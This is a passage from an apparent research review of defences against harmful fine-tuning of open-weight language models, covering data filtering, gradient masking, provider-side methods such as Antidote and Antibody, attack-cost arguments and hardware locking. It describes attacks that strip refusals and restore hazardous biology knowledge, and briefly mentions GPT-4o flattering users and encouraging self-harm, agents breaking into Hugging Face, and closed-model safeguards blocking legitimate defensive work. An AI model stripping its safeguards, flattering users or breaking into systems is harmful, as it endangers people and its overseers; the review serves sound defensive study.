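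This method handles uncertain examples better than filtering does. A harmful document that a filter misses trains the whole network. With gradient masking, the reserved units already specialise in the topic, so most of the update from an unlabelled document on that topic goes to them. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from small models trained on English and Spanish stories. Even when they left some of the Spanish unlabelled, their method removed the language more thoroughly than filtering did, though the models became somewhat worse at English.

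They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology. The table shows how much biology text each version needed before it predicted such text as well as an undefended model:

| Method | Tokens needed to recover |
| --- | --- |
| RMU, applied after pretraining | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related fields | 92 million |
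| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking therefore matches strict filtering and lasts about seven times as long as RMU. It keeps more general knowledge than filtering does for the same amount of biology removed, but needs about 6% more compute to learn the general material. Less of the unlabelled material leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but these models are tiny compared with those attackers would want.

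It also matters whether the model has already learned the hazardous knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) starts with a model that has, and tries to move the knowledge out. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and the method adds new experts that the developer can later remove. A masking rule stops new material from entering the original experts but doesn't erase what they already know, so with this rule alone the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after the new experts were removed. The method therefore adds two other mechanisms to move that knowledge out.

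### When the missing facts aren't needed

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage can also read it, which limits how much the model adds. The model may add more if the person can't understand the passage without help.

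Filters may also miss dangerous knowledge that no single document contains. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can piece together general knowledge from scattered hints, and they ask whether unsafe capabilities could emerge from filtered data. They say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. If they do, a filter that works for a model with 6.9 billion parameters may not work for one many times larger.

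Results also vary by subject. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science or engineering and less well for narrow topics. OpenAI found its own filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, possibly because of how it built the filter. Filtering is harder to apply to cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Filtering protects least against harms that depend on a model's willingness to help, because a model needs no rare facts to write abuse or to stop refusing requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of them pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. After up to 1,218 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. It was also much easier to manipulate with a prompt containing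 examples of harmful answers.

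## When the provider keeps the last step

A fine-tuning service gives the attacker much less control than open weights do, because the provider, rather than the attacker, takes the last step. The customer uploads training data and may get to choose a few hyper-parameters, such as the number of epochs (passes through the data). The provider runs the training, keeps the resulting weights and answers prompts from its own servers. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI and Mistral as providers of this kind. In its threat model, the attacker is a customer who mixes harmful examples into an ordinary dataset, and the provider controls everything else.

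This lets the provider intervene at several points:

- Before training, it can screen the data and reject harmful examples. Screening should catch openly harmful text, but it would probably miss the ordinary-looking examples that Guan and colleagues used to weaken refusals.
- During training, it can constrain the updates. A method called Lisa alternates between the customer's data and safety examples while pulling the weights back towards the original safe model. LDIFS limits how far the model's internal activations move.
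- After training, it can repair the model.
- It can also test the finished model and refuse to serve it.

If the provider hands over the weights, it loses these advantages, because the customer can go on training.

### Earlier defences at higher learning rates

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, tested whether existing defences for services depend on the training settings. (Their method is unrelated to AntiDote, which trains against generated patches.) They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on 5,000 examples, of which 20% were harmful and the rest were school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each run lasted 20 epochs. The table gives the percentage of answers to 1,000 harmful requests that a moderation model flagged, with accuracy on GSM8K in brackets:

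| Defence | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.8 (4.3) | 70.3 (14.0) | 80.1 (23.1) | 77.8 (21.9) | 79.8 (23.3) |
| RepNoise | 52.5 (4.8) | 70.1 (12.6) | 79.0 (24.9) | 80.2 (23.5) | 75.5 (24.7) |
| Vaccine | 46.5 (1.8) | 66.0 (10.9) | 79.4 (25.5) | 80.6 (24.2) | 77.5 (25.8) |
| Lisa | 52.3 (4.0) | 55.0 (5.7) | 64.4 (13.6) | 73.2 (21.9) | 77.3 (24.7) |
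| LDIFS | 53.2 (4.0) | 56.1 (4.8) | 59.0 (5.4) | 68.5 (6.1) | 78.5 (14.1) |
| Antidote | 53.5 (4.1) | 61.8 (11.2) | 65.6 (17.5) | 65.3 (16.1) | 68.8 (20.4) |

The columns are learning rates. RepNoise and Vaccine, which act only before the customer's training, made almost no difference at rates of 0.00001 and above. Lisa and LDIFS, which act during training, kept some effect at higher rates but had lost nearly all of it by 0.001.

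Training for more epochs had a similar effect. At a learning rate of 0.0001, Lisa's share of flagged answers rose from 55% after one epoch to 75% after 40, and LDIFS's rose from 57% to 72%. Huang and colleagues explain that a high rate or a long run moves the weights too far from the safe model for these methods to keep them close.

A provider could respond by allowing only low learning rates and short runs, but then customers wouldn't get the performance they paid for. At the lowest learning rate, no model scored above 5% in mathematics. Lisa's accuracy after one epoch was also under 5%, and it passed 20% only at settings where Lisa had lost most of its protection. But Lisa does more than slow learning. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it reached about the same accuracy as undefended training at 0.000001, and its share of flagged answers was 6 points lower.

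### Pruning the fine-tuned model

Antidote leaves the customer's training alone and changes the model afterwards. The provider runs 2,000 harmful prompts and answers through the fine-tuned model and gives each weight $w_j$ a score:

$$h_j = \lvert w_j\rvert \times \text{average of } \lVert X_j\rVert$$

Here $X_j$ is the input that the weight multiplies. A weight of 0.5 with a typical input size of 2 scores 1.0, while a weight of 0.8 with an input size of 0.5 scores 0.4. The provider then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, normally the top 20% but the top 5% in the GSM8K tests. This adds about 2% to the total training time.

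The calculation uses only the finished weights and the provider's own harmful examples, so it works the same way whatever learning rate, optimiser or number of epochs produced the model. In this sense Antidote doesn't depend on these settings, a claim the 2025 conference version repeats. But the settings affect the weights Antidote has to repair, so the result can still vary. The share of flagged answers rose from 62% at a learning rate of 0.000001 to 69% at 0.001, a smaller rise than under Lisa or LDIFS.

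The repair is only partial. On SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, fine-tuning with 20% harmful data gave 79% flagged answers, and Antidote reduced this to 65%. Fine-tuning on harmless data alone gave 52%, so Antidote undid a little over half of the harm from the attack, on a model that wasn't very safe to begin with. It also costs accuracy. Across the five learning rates in the table, average accuracy fell from 17.3% to 13.9%. (The text of the 2024 version puts the loss at 0.38 points, which doesn't match its own figures.)

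Huang and colleagues describe the pruned weights as the harmful ones, but their own tests support this only modestly. Scoring the weights with harmless data instead of harmful data raised the share of flagged answers by only 1.1 points on average. When they used no data and pruned the largest weights, the share was 72%, compared with about 69% when they used 1,000 harmful examples. Much of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the model in general.

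Later work suggests the same. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that adding purely random changes to a fine-tuned model's weights could restore its safety. Their method adapts the changes to the model, and they report that it cut average harmful scores by up to 21.2% while maintaining performance on the customer's task. What a model learns from harmful fine-tuning can therefore be fragile too, but this helps a defender only if they can act after the attack.

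### Giving harmful examples less weight

Antibody combines a defence before training with one during it. The first part, like Booster, flattens the harmful loss around the model's starting weights. The second part changes how much each of the customer's examples counts. For a prompt $x_i$ with target answer $y_i$, the provider compares the probability that the model gives to that answer with the probability it gives to a standard refusal $y_{\text{ref}}$:

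$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 across the batch, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply they differ. Suppose $\tau = 1$ and a batch has 13 benign examples with a score of 2 each and 3 harmful ones with a score of −2 each. Ordinary training would give the harmful examples 19% of the total weight, but this weighting gives them 0.4%.

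On Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on GSM8K with 20% harmful data, Antibody reduced flagged answers from 23.9% to 1.2%. Flattening the harmful loss reduced them to 13.0%, and adding the weighting during fine-tuning reduced them to 4.4%. The rest of the reduction came from training the model, before the customer's data arrives, to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step. A developer releasing open weights could use only the parts that come before fine-tuning, since the weighting requires control of the customer's run, as Zloczower and colleagues point out.

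The result was weaker on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where 24% of answers were flagged with Antibody and 11% with Lisa. General instructions may be harder to distinguish from harmful requests than mathematics problems are. This test also used 100 epochs and a single seed.

Antibody's main tests fix the optimiser, the warm-up and the learning rate (0.00001), and use 20 epochs on the other tasks. In separate tests, the share of flagged answers stayed below 10% for runs of up to 100 epochs, but rose sharply once the learning rate reached 0.0001, the default in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Even a provider that controls every update can therefore lose protection if it lets customers choose the learning rate freely.

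Whatever the learning rate, a batch made up entirely of harmful examples also still produces a full update, because the weights always add up to 1. Nguyen and colleagues tested datasets that were at most 25% harmful, so a provider using Antibody would still need to screen out mostly harmful datasets.

### A limit on each update

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, constrain the training more directly. They keep a set of safety examples and measure the rise $\Delta_i$ in the loss on each one since fine-tuning began. The chance constraint allows at most a share $\alpha$ of the examples to have a rise above $\tau$ (here a threshold, not a temperature). They set $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.1$. This limits the number of severe failures, which an average could hide if there were only a few.

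Counting violations gives no useful gradient, so they replace the count with a stricter smooth condition:

$$g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(1 + 10(\Delta_i - 0.1),\, 0\big) - 0.05 \le 0$$

With these settings, the expression inside the maximum simplifies to $10\Delta_i$. The condition then requires the average rise, counting any fall as zero, to be at most 0.005, so improvements on some examples can't cancel out damage to others.

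At each step, the provider corrects the customer's gradient by the smallest amount that keeps $g$ within its limit. Suppose the customer's task has gradient $(1, 0)$, the constraint has gradient $(-0.6, 0.8)$, and $g$ is exactly at its limit. An ordinary step in direction $(-1, 0)$ would increase $g$. The corrected direction is $(-0.64, -0.48)$, which leaves $g$ unchanged to a first approximation and still lowers the task loss at 64% of the original rate. The provider uses this geometry to balance the customer's task against safety, much as the attacker in the discussion of SEAM used it to balance harmful and benign training.

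Entesari and Fazlyab also scale the correction according to the learning rate so that, to a first approximation, any single step brings $g$ back within its limit. But the approximation gets worse as steps get longer. They also estimate the gradients from batches of ten examples and train with AdamW, which rescales the corrected step.

Their tests can't show how much this matters, because they fix the learning rate at 0.00001 and also hold the schedule, batch size, LoRA rank and number of epochs constant. Only the share of harmful data, from 5% to 50%, and the random seed vary. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K with 50% harmful data:

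| Method | When it acts | Flagged answers | GSM8K accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe model before fine-tuning | – | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| No defence | – | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Vaccine | Before training | 69.7% | 37.8% |
| Booster | Before training | 71.5% | 42.7% |
| Antibody | Before and during | 51.9% | 38.3% |
| Lisa | During | 53.2% | 29.0% |
| SafeGrad | During | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Chance constraint | During | 36.0% | 26.7% |
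| SafeLoRA | After | 35.8% | 13.5% |

The chance constraint kept the model about as safe as it was at the start, but the model learned much less mathematics than it would have without a defence. SafeLoRA, which projects the finished LoRA update onto directions associated with safety, kept harm equally low but also appears to have undone the customer's training. With 5% harmful data, a more plausible level for accidental contamination, many customers would probably prefer SafeGrad, which removes conflicts between the task gradient and a safety gradient. SafeGrad reached 62% accuracy with 42% of answers flagged, while the chance constraint reached 40% accuracy with 39% flagged. The chance constraint also roughly doubles the time per training step.

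A constraint of this kind only preserves the safety of the model it starts from. For Llama-3.1-8B, the preliminary safety training had raised flagged answers from 55% to 79%, and the constraint kept them there. When Entesari and Fazlyab started from a Qwen-3.5-4B model prepared with Antibody's first stage, flagged answers rose from 20% to 35% on GSM8K despite the constraint. They suggest that the loss on the safety examples doesn't fully capture the extra safety.

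### Refusing to serve the model

None of these experiments lets the provider withhold a model, which may be its strongest option. A service can test every fine-tuned model and serve only those below its threshold $\phi$. If a run produces a harmful model with probability $p$ and the test misses it with probability $m$, the earlier formula for at least one success in $n$ attempts becomes

$$1 - (1 - pm)^n$$

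With $p = 0.2$ and a test that misses 5% of harmful models, a customer who makes five attempts has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 67% when nobody checks. A hundred attempts would raise that chance to 63%, but the provider can see them and close the account. The formula assumes that misses are independent. A customer who finds a blind spot in the test, such as a hidden trigger that the provider doesn't know to try, can exploit it repeatedly.

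### Free choice or the last move

The GSM8K comparison comes closest to separating the two sources of difficulty, because the attacker chose only the data and not the hyper-parameters. Even so, Vaccine and Booster, which are applied before the attack, did worse than no defence. Under the same training recipe, the chance constraint and SafeLoRA, which let the provider act later, kept harm near its starting level but considerably reduced accuracy.

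Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that Booster reduced flagged answers from 24% to 9% on Llama-2-7B at the same learning rate and number of epochs, but with 20% harmful data. A defence installed beforehand can therefore work if the training recipe and data are mild enough. Letting the attacker choose the hyper-parameters removes that protection, and it also weakens defences that act during training, as the results for Lisa and Antibody show.

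No experiment here varies both who chooses the hyper-parameters and who acts last on the model, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. Acting last probably matters more. A provider that let customers pick any learning rate, but could test, repair and withhold the resulting models, would be better placed than a developer who could fix the learning rate of every attack but never saw the model again. Fixing the learning rate offers less protection because useful fine-tuning already requires learning rates and run lengths at which several of the earlier defences fail.

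## The general case against lasting safeguards, and the replies

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can train them further and the developer can't respond, so some people conclude that safeguards in open weights are worthless. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls them "effectively meaningless". Casper and colleagues make the more careful claim that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make harmful training "sufficiently onerous". The arguments behind views like these don't all support the same conclusion.

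### Starting again from random weights

The simplest argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can replace all of them, for instance with random numbers.
2. With enough compute, data and skill, they can then train a model that is as capable as the released one and has no safeguards.
3. Therefore no safeguard in the weights can withstand an attacker with an unlimited budget.

The argument is valid and both premises are true. Let $K$ be the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, and $c^*(\theta)$ the cost of the cheapest successful attack on the released weights $\theta$. Training from scratch is always one of the options, so

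$$c^*(\theta) \le K$$

However, an attacker with a budget of at least $K$ doesn't need the released weights, because they could train their own model. By the same reasoning, keeping a model secret would be pointless. The argument therefore shows only that a claim about durability must assume a budget below $K$. A general case against safeguards would have to show that $c^*$ always stays far below $K$. Nobody has shown that, although Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of defences that slow training down, including their own, at the price of making the model larger.

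NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that customising a model typically takes much less knowledge, money and compute than training a new one. It expects the gap to widen.

Other open models can set a lower ceiling than $K$. If removing one model's safeguard costs $1 million but removing an equally capable model's safeguard costs $50, the attacker will pay $50. This is one reason to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus in favour of this standard. The alternatives also improve quickly. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla estimates that open models match closed ones after about 4.4 months. A durable safeguard on a single open model may therefore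 matter for only months, unless other developers protect their models too.

### Committing first

A second argument is that any defence should eventually fail because the developer has to move first. The developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded, while attackers can study them for as long as they like and use methods invented after release.

The premise about the developer is well supported. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

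But the conclusion doesn't follow from the order of moves alone. The designers of a cipher also commit first. They publish the algorithm, and an attacker can record an encrypted message and work on it for decades, but good ciphers still hold because the attacker doesn't have the key. An open-weight download, by contrast, has to include everything needed to run the model. A defence that commits first needs to keep something from the attacker, and most of the defences covered so far don't. RepNoise and TAR left the dangerous knowledge in the weights. Filtering the pretraining data keeps something back, but only from attackers who can't get the missing material elsewhere.

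It also matters how long a safeguard holds before someone breaks it. One that lasted three years could be very useful if other protections were ready by then. The record so far is much worse, since Qi and colleagues published successful attacks on TAR about four months after the first version of the TAR paper.

### What a limited number of tests can support

Testing can't prove that a safeguard holds against every fine-tuning recipe, because there are far too many to try. Casper and colleagues add that nobody understands in general which attacks a tester needs to run and which are redundant.

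This is correct, but it applies to most engineering. Engineers test a bridge under some loads and rely on knowing how it behaves in between. A similar approach could work here if a model's harmfulness changed gradually with the attacker's settings. Suppose, for illustration, that harmfulness could change by at most 0.2 per doubling of the learning rate. The range from 0.000001 to 0.001 spans about ten doublings, so 11 tests, each at about twice the previous rate, would leave every untested rate within half a doubling of a tested one. The worst case could then be at most 0.1 above the highest score in the tests.

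In practice, covering four settings in the same way would take $11^4 = 14{,}641$ runs, and the possible error would grow to 0.4. A more important problem is that there's little reason to expect results to change gradually with current defences. With TAR, the order of the training examples could decide whether an attack succeeded. A defence with more predictable results would be easier to certify, even if it were no stronger on average.

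A guarantee can also be useful without covering everything. A safe with a TL-15 rating is rated to hold for 15 minutes, which is long enough for a shop whose alarm brings the police within ten.

The comparison is weakest here, because no police will come to stop an attack on a downloaded model. A rating in minutes or training steps would mean little by itself. Readers would need the total cost of an attack, to compare with the resources of the people they're worried about. The rating would also need a date, because it couldn't cover methods that researchers discover later. Safeguards that resist some kinds of tampering can fail against others, as Casper and colleagues note, so a rating for fine-tuning wouldn't cover other changes to a model.

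The failures of past defences are limited evidence too. Qi and colleagues say that further work might improve the methods they broke. Casper and colleagues suggest ideas such as running tamper-resistance training for much longer, starting it during pretraining, or training against more varied attacks, but they also think there may be fundamental limits on how deeply any method can remove knowledge after pretraining. The record so far is a good reason to expect little from another defence that trains a model that already has the harmful knowledge against a narrow set of simulated attacks, but a weaker reason to give up on defences that work differently.

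### What an attack costs

The argument from cost is more practical:

1. Thousands of steps of fine-tuning may cost only tens of dollars.
2. Anyone serious about causing severe harm can spend that much.
3. Therefore even a defence that resists thousands of steps won't stop them.

The first premise is the estimate by Casper and colleagues mentioned earlier, and a rough calculation supports it for small models. The 1,000-step attack on TAR with the longer warm-up took an estimated $8.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations. If a rented GPU performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second and costs $3 an hour, the attack takes about 37 minutes and costs just under $2. Ten times as many steps would take about six hours and cost $18.

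Fine-tuning the largest models costs more. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight top-end GPUs to run. Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more. At an assumed $6 per GPU per hour, 64 GPUs cost about $9,200 a day, and fine-tuning a model normally needs more memory than running it. An estimate of tens of dollars is therefore probably too low for the most capable open models, though a small organisation could still afford the actual cost.

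A recent study of several open-weight models also supports this view. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research institute's work on AI and biotechnology, says her team found that the models' capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

Compute isn't the only cost. If a share $q$ of the recipes an attacker might choose would work, a simple estimate of the total is

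$$\text{total cost} \approx \frac{c_{\text{run}} + c_{\text{check}}}{q} + c_{\text{data}} + c_{\text{skill}}$$

where $c_{\text{run}}$ is the cost of one run, $c_{\text{check}}$ the cost of testing the resulting model, and the other terms are the cost of getting suitable data and expertise. With $20 runs, free checking and one recipe in 20 working, the first term is $400.

Defences would have to raise these costs enormously to matter to a well-funded attacker. Raising the cost from $20 to $1 million, for example, means multiplying it by 50,000. In the learning-rate sweep by Rosati and colleagues, for most of the rates where the attack succeeded, TAR slowed it by a factor of three or four.

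Data may be the more promising obstacle. Casper and colleagues say it's unclear how much the need for data limits attackers, and the answer probably depends on the safeguard. An attacker who only wants to remove refusals can use public datasets. Restoring specialised knowledge takes material that someone has to find and select, which is easier for an expert than for a novice.

### When one success can be copied

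Making harmful fine-tuning harder helps against accidents. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions does not want to remove its safeguards, so even a defence that a determined attacker could beat in an afternoon may be enough. Rosati and colleagues distinguish this "safety regime" from a "security regime" with motivated attackers. They see value in slowing harmful training in the safety regime, even though their own method has limits in the security regime.

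Unskilled attackers might fail to remove a safeguard themselves, but they can download a model from someone who succeeded. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed, and that hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release.

To see what copying does, suppose that 5,000 people have the skill to remove a safeguard, and that each has a 0.1% chance of doing it and publishing the result. The chance that at least one of them does so is

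$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%$$

If a better defence makes each person ten times less likely to succeed and publish, the chance that an unprotected copy becomes available falls to about 39%. That's a real improvement, but it's less than a threefold reduction. Once a copy is available, everyone else only needs to download it.

Takedowns and a shortage of people willing to publish could each limit the effect of copying. Hosting sites can remove altered models, although Casper and colleagues say that platforms like Hugging Face struggle to identify them reliably. Tracing the ancestry of every model on the platform with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and a takedown doesn't reach private copies. The number of people willing to publish depends on what the safeguard protects. Many people dislike refusals for harmless reasons, so somebody will almost always share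 a model that never refuses. Fewer people have an innocent reason to restore detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and a group that spent a lot of money doing so for an attack would probably keep the result to itself.

For a severe harm, then, the cost of an attack has to exceed the budget of anyone who would share the result and of any group that would use it privately. What the average attacker would have to pay matters little. A cost of $10,000 might deter most hobbyists but would hardly affect a well-funded group.

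How much the model adds to an attack also matters. Guerra describes getting information out of a model as one small step in a long process, since the attacker still has to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. RAND's biosecurity strategy, published in August (2026), distinguishes between kinds of attacker. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources, while higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught may work better against a well-funded group or a state programme. The strategy combines nine measures, including safeguards for open models, screening of customers who order biological materials, monitoring of AI use, and rapid response to outbreaks. A weak safeguard can still be of some use in such a system because an attacker has to get past the other barriers too.

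### Testing the model as if its safeguards had failed

A developer can also assume that the safeguards will fail and ask how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with good technical skills and a GPU budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker using OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it target answers to copy. Starting from a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, they did three things:

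- They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. With mild tuning of the hyper-parameters, refusals fell to nearly zero and general ability stayed intact.
- They trained it on biology, combining expert datasets with practice in using a web browser. They also had it look for mistakes in laboratory procedures, a skill in which it was far behind human experts.
- They trained it on 264 hacking exercises, in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text, and gave it a command line and a browser.

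They were looking for what OpenAI calls High capability. In biology, this means that a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so they used o3 for comparison. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse.

After the biology training, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20% on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scores zero on these questions because it refuses to answer. The fine-tuned version fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points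 better than DeepSeek R1-0528, another open model, with browsing.

Training on hacking exercises made little difference. Any improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and o3 did better. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which this training did little to fix.

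According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either area. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so it considered the release unlikely to add much to what open models could do in biology.

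This is a sensible way to make a release decision, because the decision doesn't depend on refusals surviving. But it still relies on limited testing. OpenAI didn't find a way to reach High capability, but a later attacker might. Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the danger because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. On the other hand, they compared gpt-oss with other open models that they hadn't fine-tuned, so gpt-oss probably added even less to what was already available than the scores suggest.

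The approach also works only while models are weak enough. Wallace and colleagues expect that, if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach High capability. A developer who assumed that safeguards would fail would have to keep such a model's weights private. Developers who judge each release only against existing open models could fail to notice that they are nearing that point. Ten releases that each add 3 points to a test score would add 30 points in total, but none of them would look like a large step. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

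### Have other developers done the same?

Few developers appear to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language-model families of 2025, as of October, and found no tampering tests apart from OpenAI's and no mention of staged releases or training for tamper resistance. Developers may have taken such steps without reporting them, but outsiders can't rely on unpublished tests.

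A later and larger review found little improvement. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed ways to evaluate models whose weights are public and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none. The family that met all four may well be gpt-oss, which came out during that period. The criteria differ from OpenAI's test, so the review doesn't rule out that another developer ran a similar one, but it suggests that such testing hadn't become normal by the spring of 2026.

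Cost may be part of the reason, because a small developer can't match OpenAI's training system or a seven-figure budget. But it could at least remove its model's refusals and measure what the model can do without them, and Guerra's account suggests this is cheap.

Some developers have instead cited pretraining data filtering as a reason to publish weights, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Because fine-tuning restored the missing abilities of filtered protein models so well, these developers should still test what happens when an attacker supplies the missing data.

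Developers can also delay publishing a model's weights, since they can't reverse that step. Casper and colleagues describe staged releases, in which a developer first gives a model to a small group or offers it through a hosted service, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights only later. A fine-tuning service can be one of these stages. If the aim is to learn what people would do with open weights, the developer might leave the training data unrestricted and watch for misuse while it's still possible to withdraw the model. This won't reveal the plans of a patient attacker, who can wait for the full release, but it should reveal many accidents and some casual misuse.

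### Locking the weights to hardware or encrypting them

A cipher works because the attacker lacks the key, and two proposals are meant to give model developers the same advantage. Casper and colleagues discuss both as possible intermediate stages before an open release.

Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips. In a typical design, the developer encrypts the weights before distributing them. Before releasing the key, the developer's server requests a signed statement from the chip identifying the software it is running, a process called attestation. If the software is on the approved list, the chip receives the key and decrypts the weights in protected memory that its owner can't read. The owner can then use the model on their own machine but can't copy the weights out and train them.

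Hardware locking would stop every fine-tuning recipe at once, as long as the hardware stayed secure. But the attacker has the machine and can try to break into it. Copying is a problem here too, because extracting the weights from a single chip would turn the model into an ordinary open-weight model for everybody. Casper and colleagues also point out that the required hardware is highly specialised and may be too expensive for developers with fewer resources. They expect hardware locking to help only in niche applications, if at all.

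Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. As a toy example, suppose a developer hides every number by multiplying it by a secret key of 7. The numbers 3 and 2 become 21 and 14. Someone without the key can add them to get 35, and the developer can divide by 7 to recover the right answer, 5. Real schemes are far harder to break and also support multiplication, which a language model needs. A developer could publish a model encrypted this way and be the only one able to encrypt inputs for it. Users would have to send each prompt to the developer first, and an attacker would need the developer's cooperation to train on harmful examples.

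The obstacle is scale. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, according to Casper and colleagues, but gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

A simpler option is to split the model, so that the user's machine runs some layers and the developer's server runs the rest. However, attackers can easily reconstruct the private part if it's small, at least in the small models researchers have tested. Keeping more of the model private makes it more like an ordinary hosted service. The two machines must also communicate for every generated word, which slows the model down.

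All three methods protect the model by taking away part of what makes it open, and Casper and colleagues don't count any of them as an open-weight release in the traditional sense. With the encrypted or split model, users depend on the developer's server for every answer. With the locked model, they may be able to work offline, but they can't examine the weights or change them without permission. If the developer closes down or changes its policy, users may lose the model.

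These losses would affect defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. CBS News reports that the safeguards on advanced closed models had blocked the company's attempts to reverse-engineer the attack, because they misclassified the work as an attempted exploit. With a locked model, Hugging Face would have needed the developer's approval to change safeguards that blocked its work. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a related argument in a letter that month. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them, partly because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.
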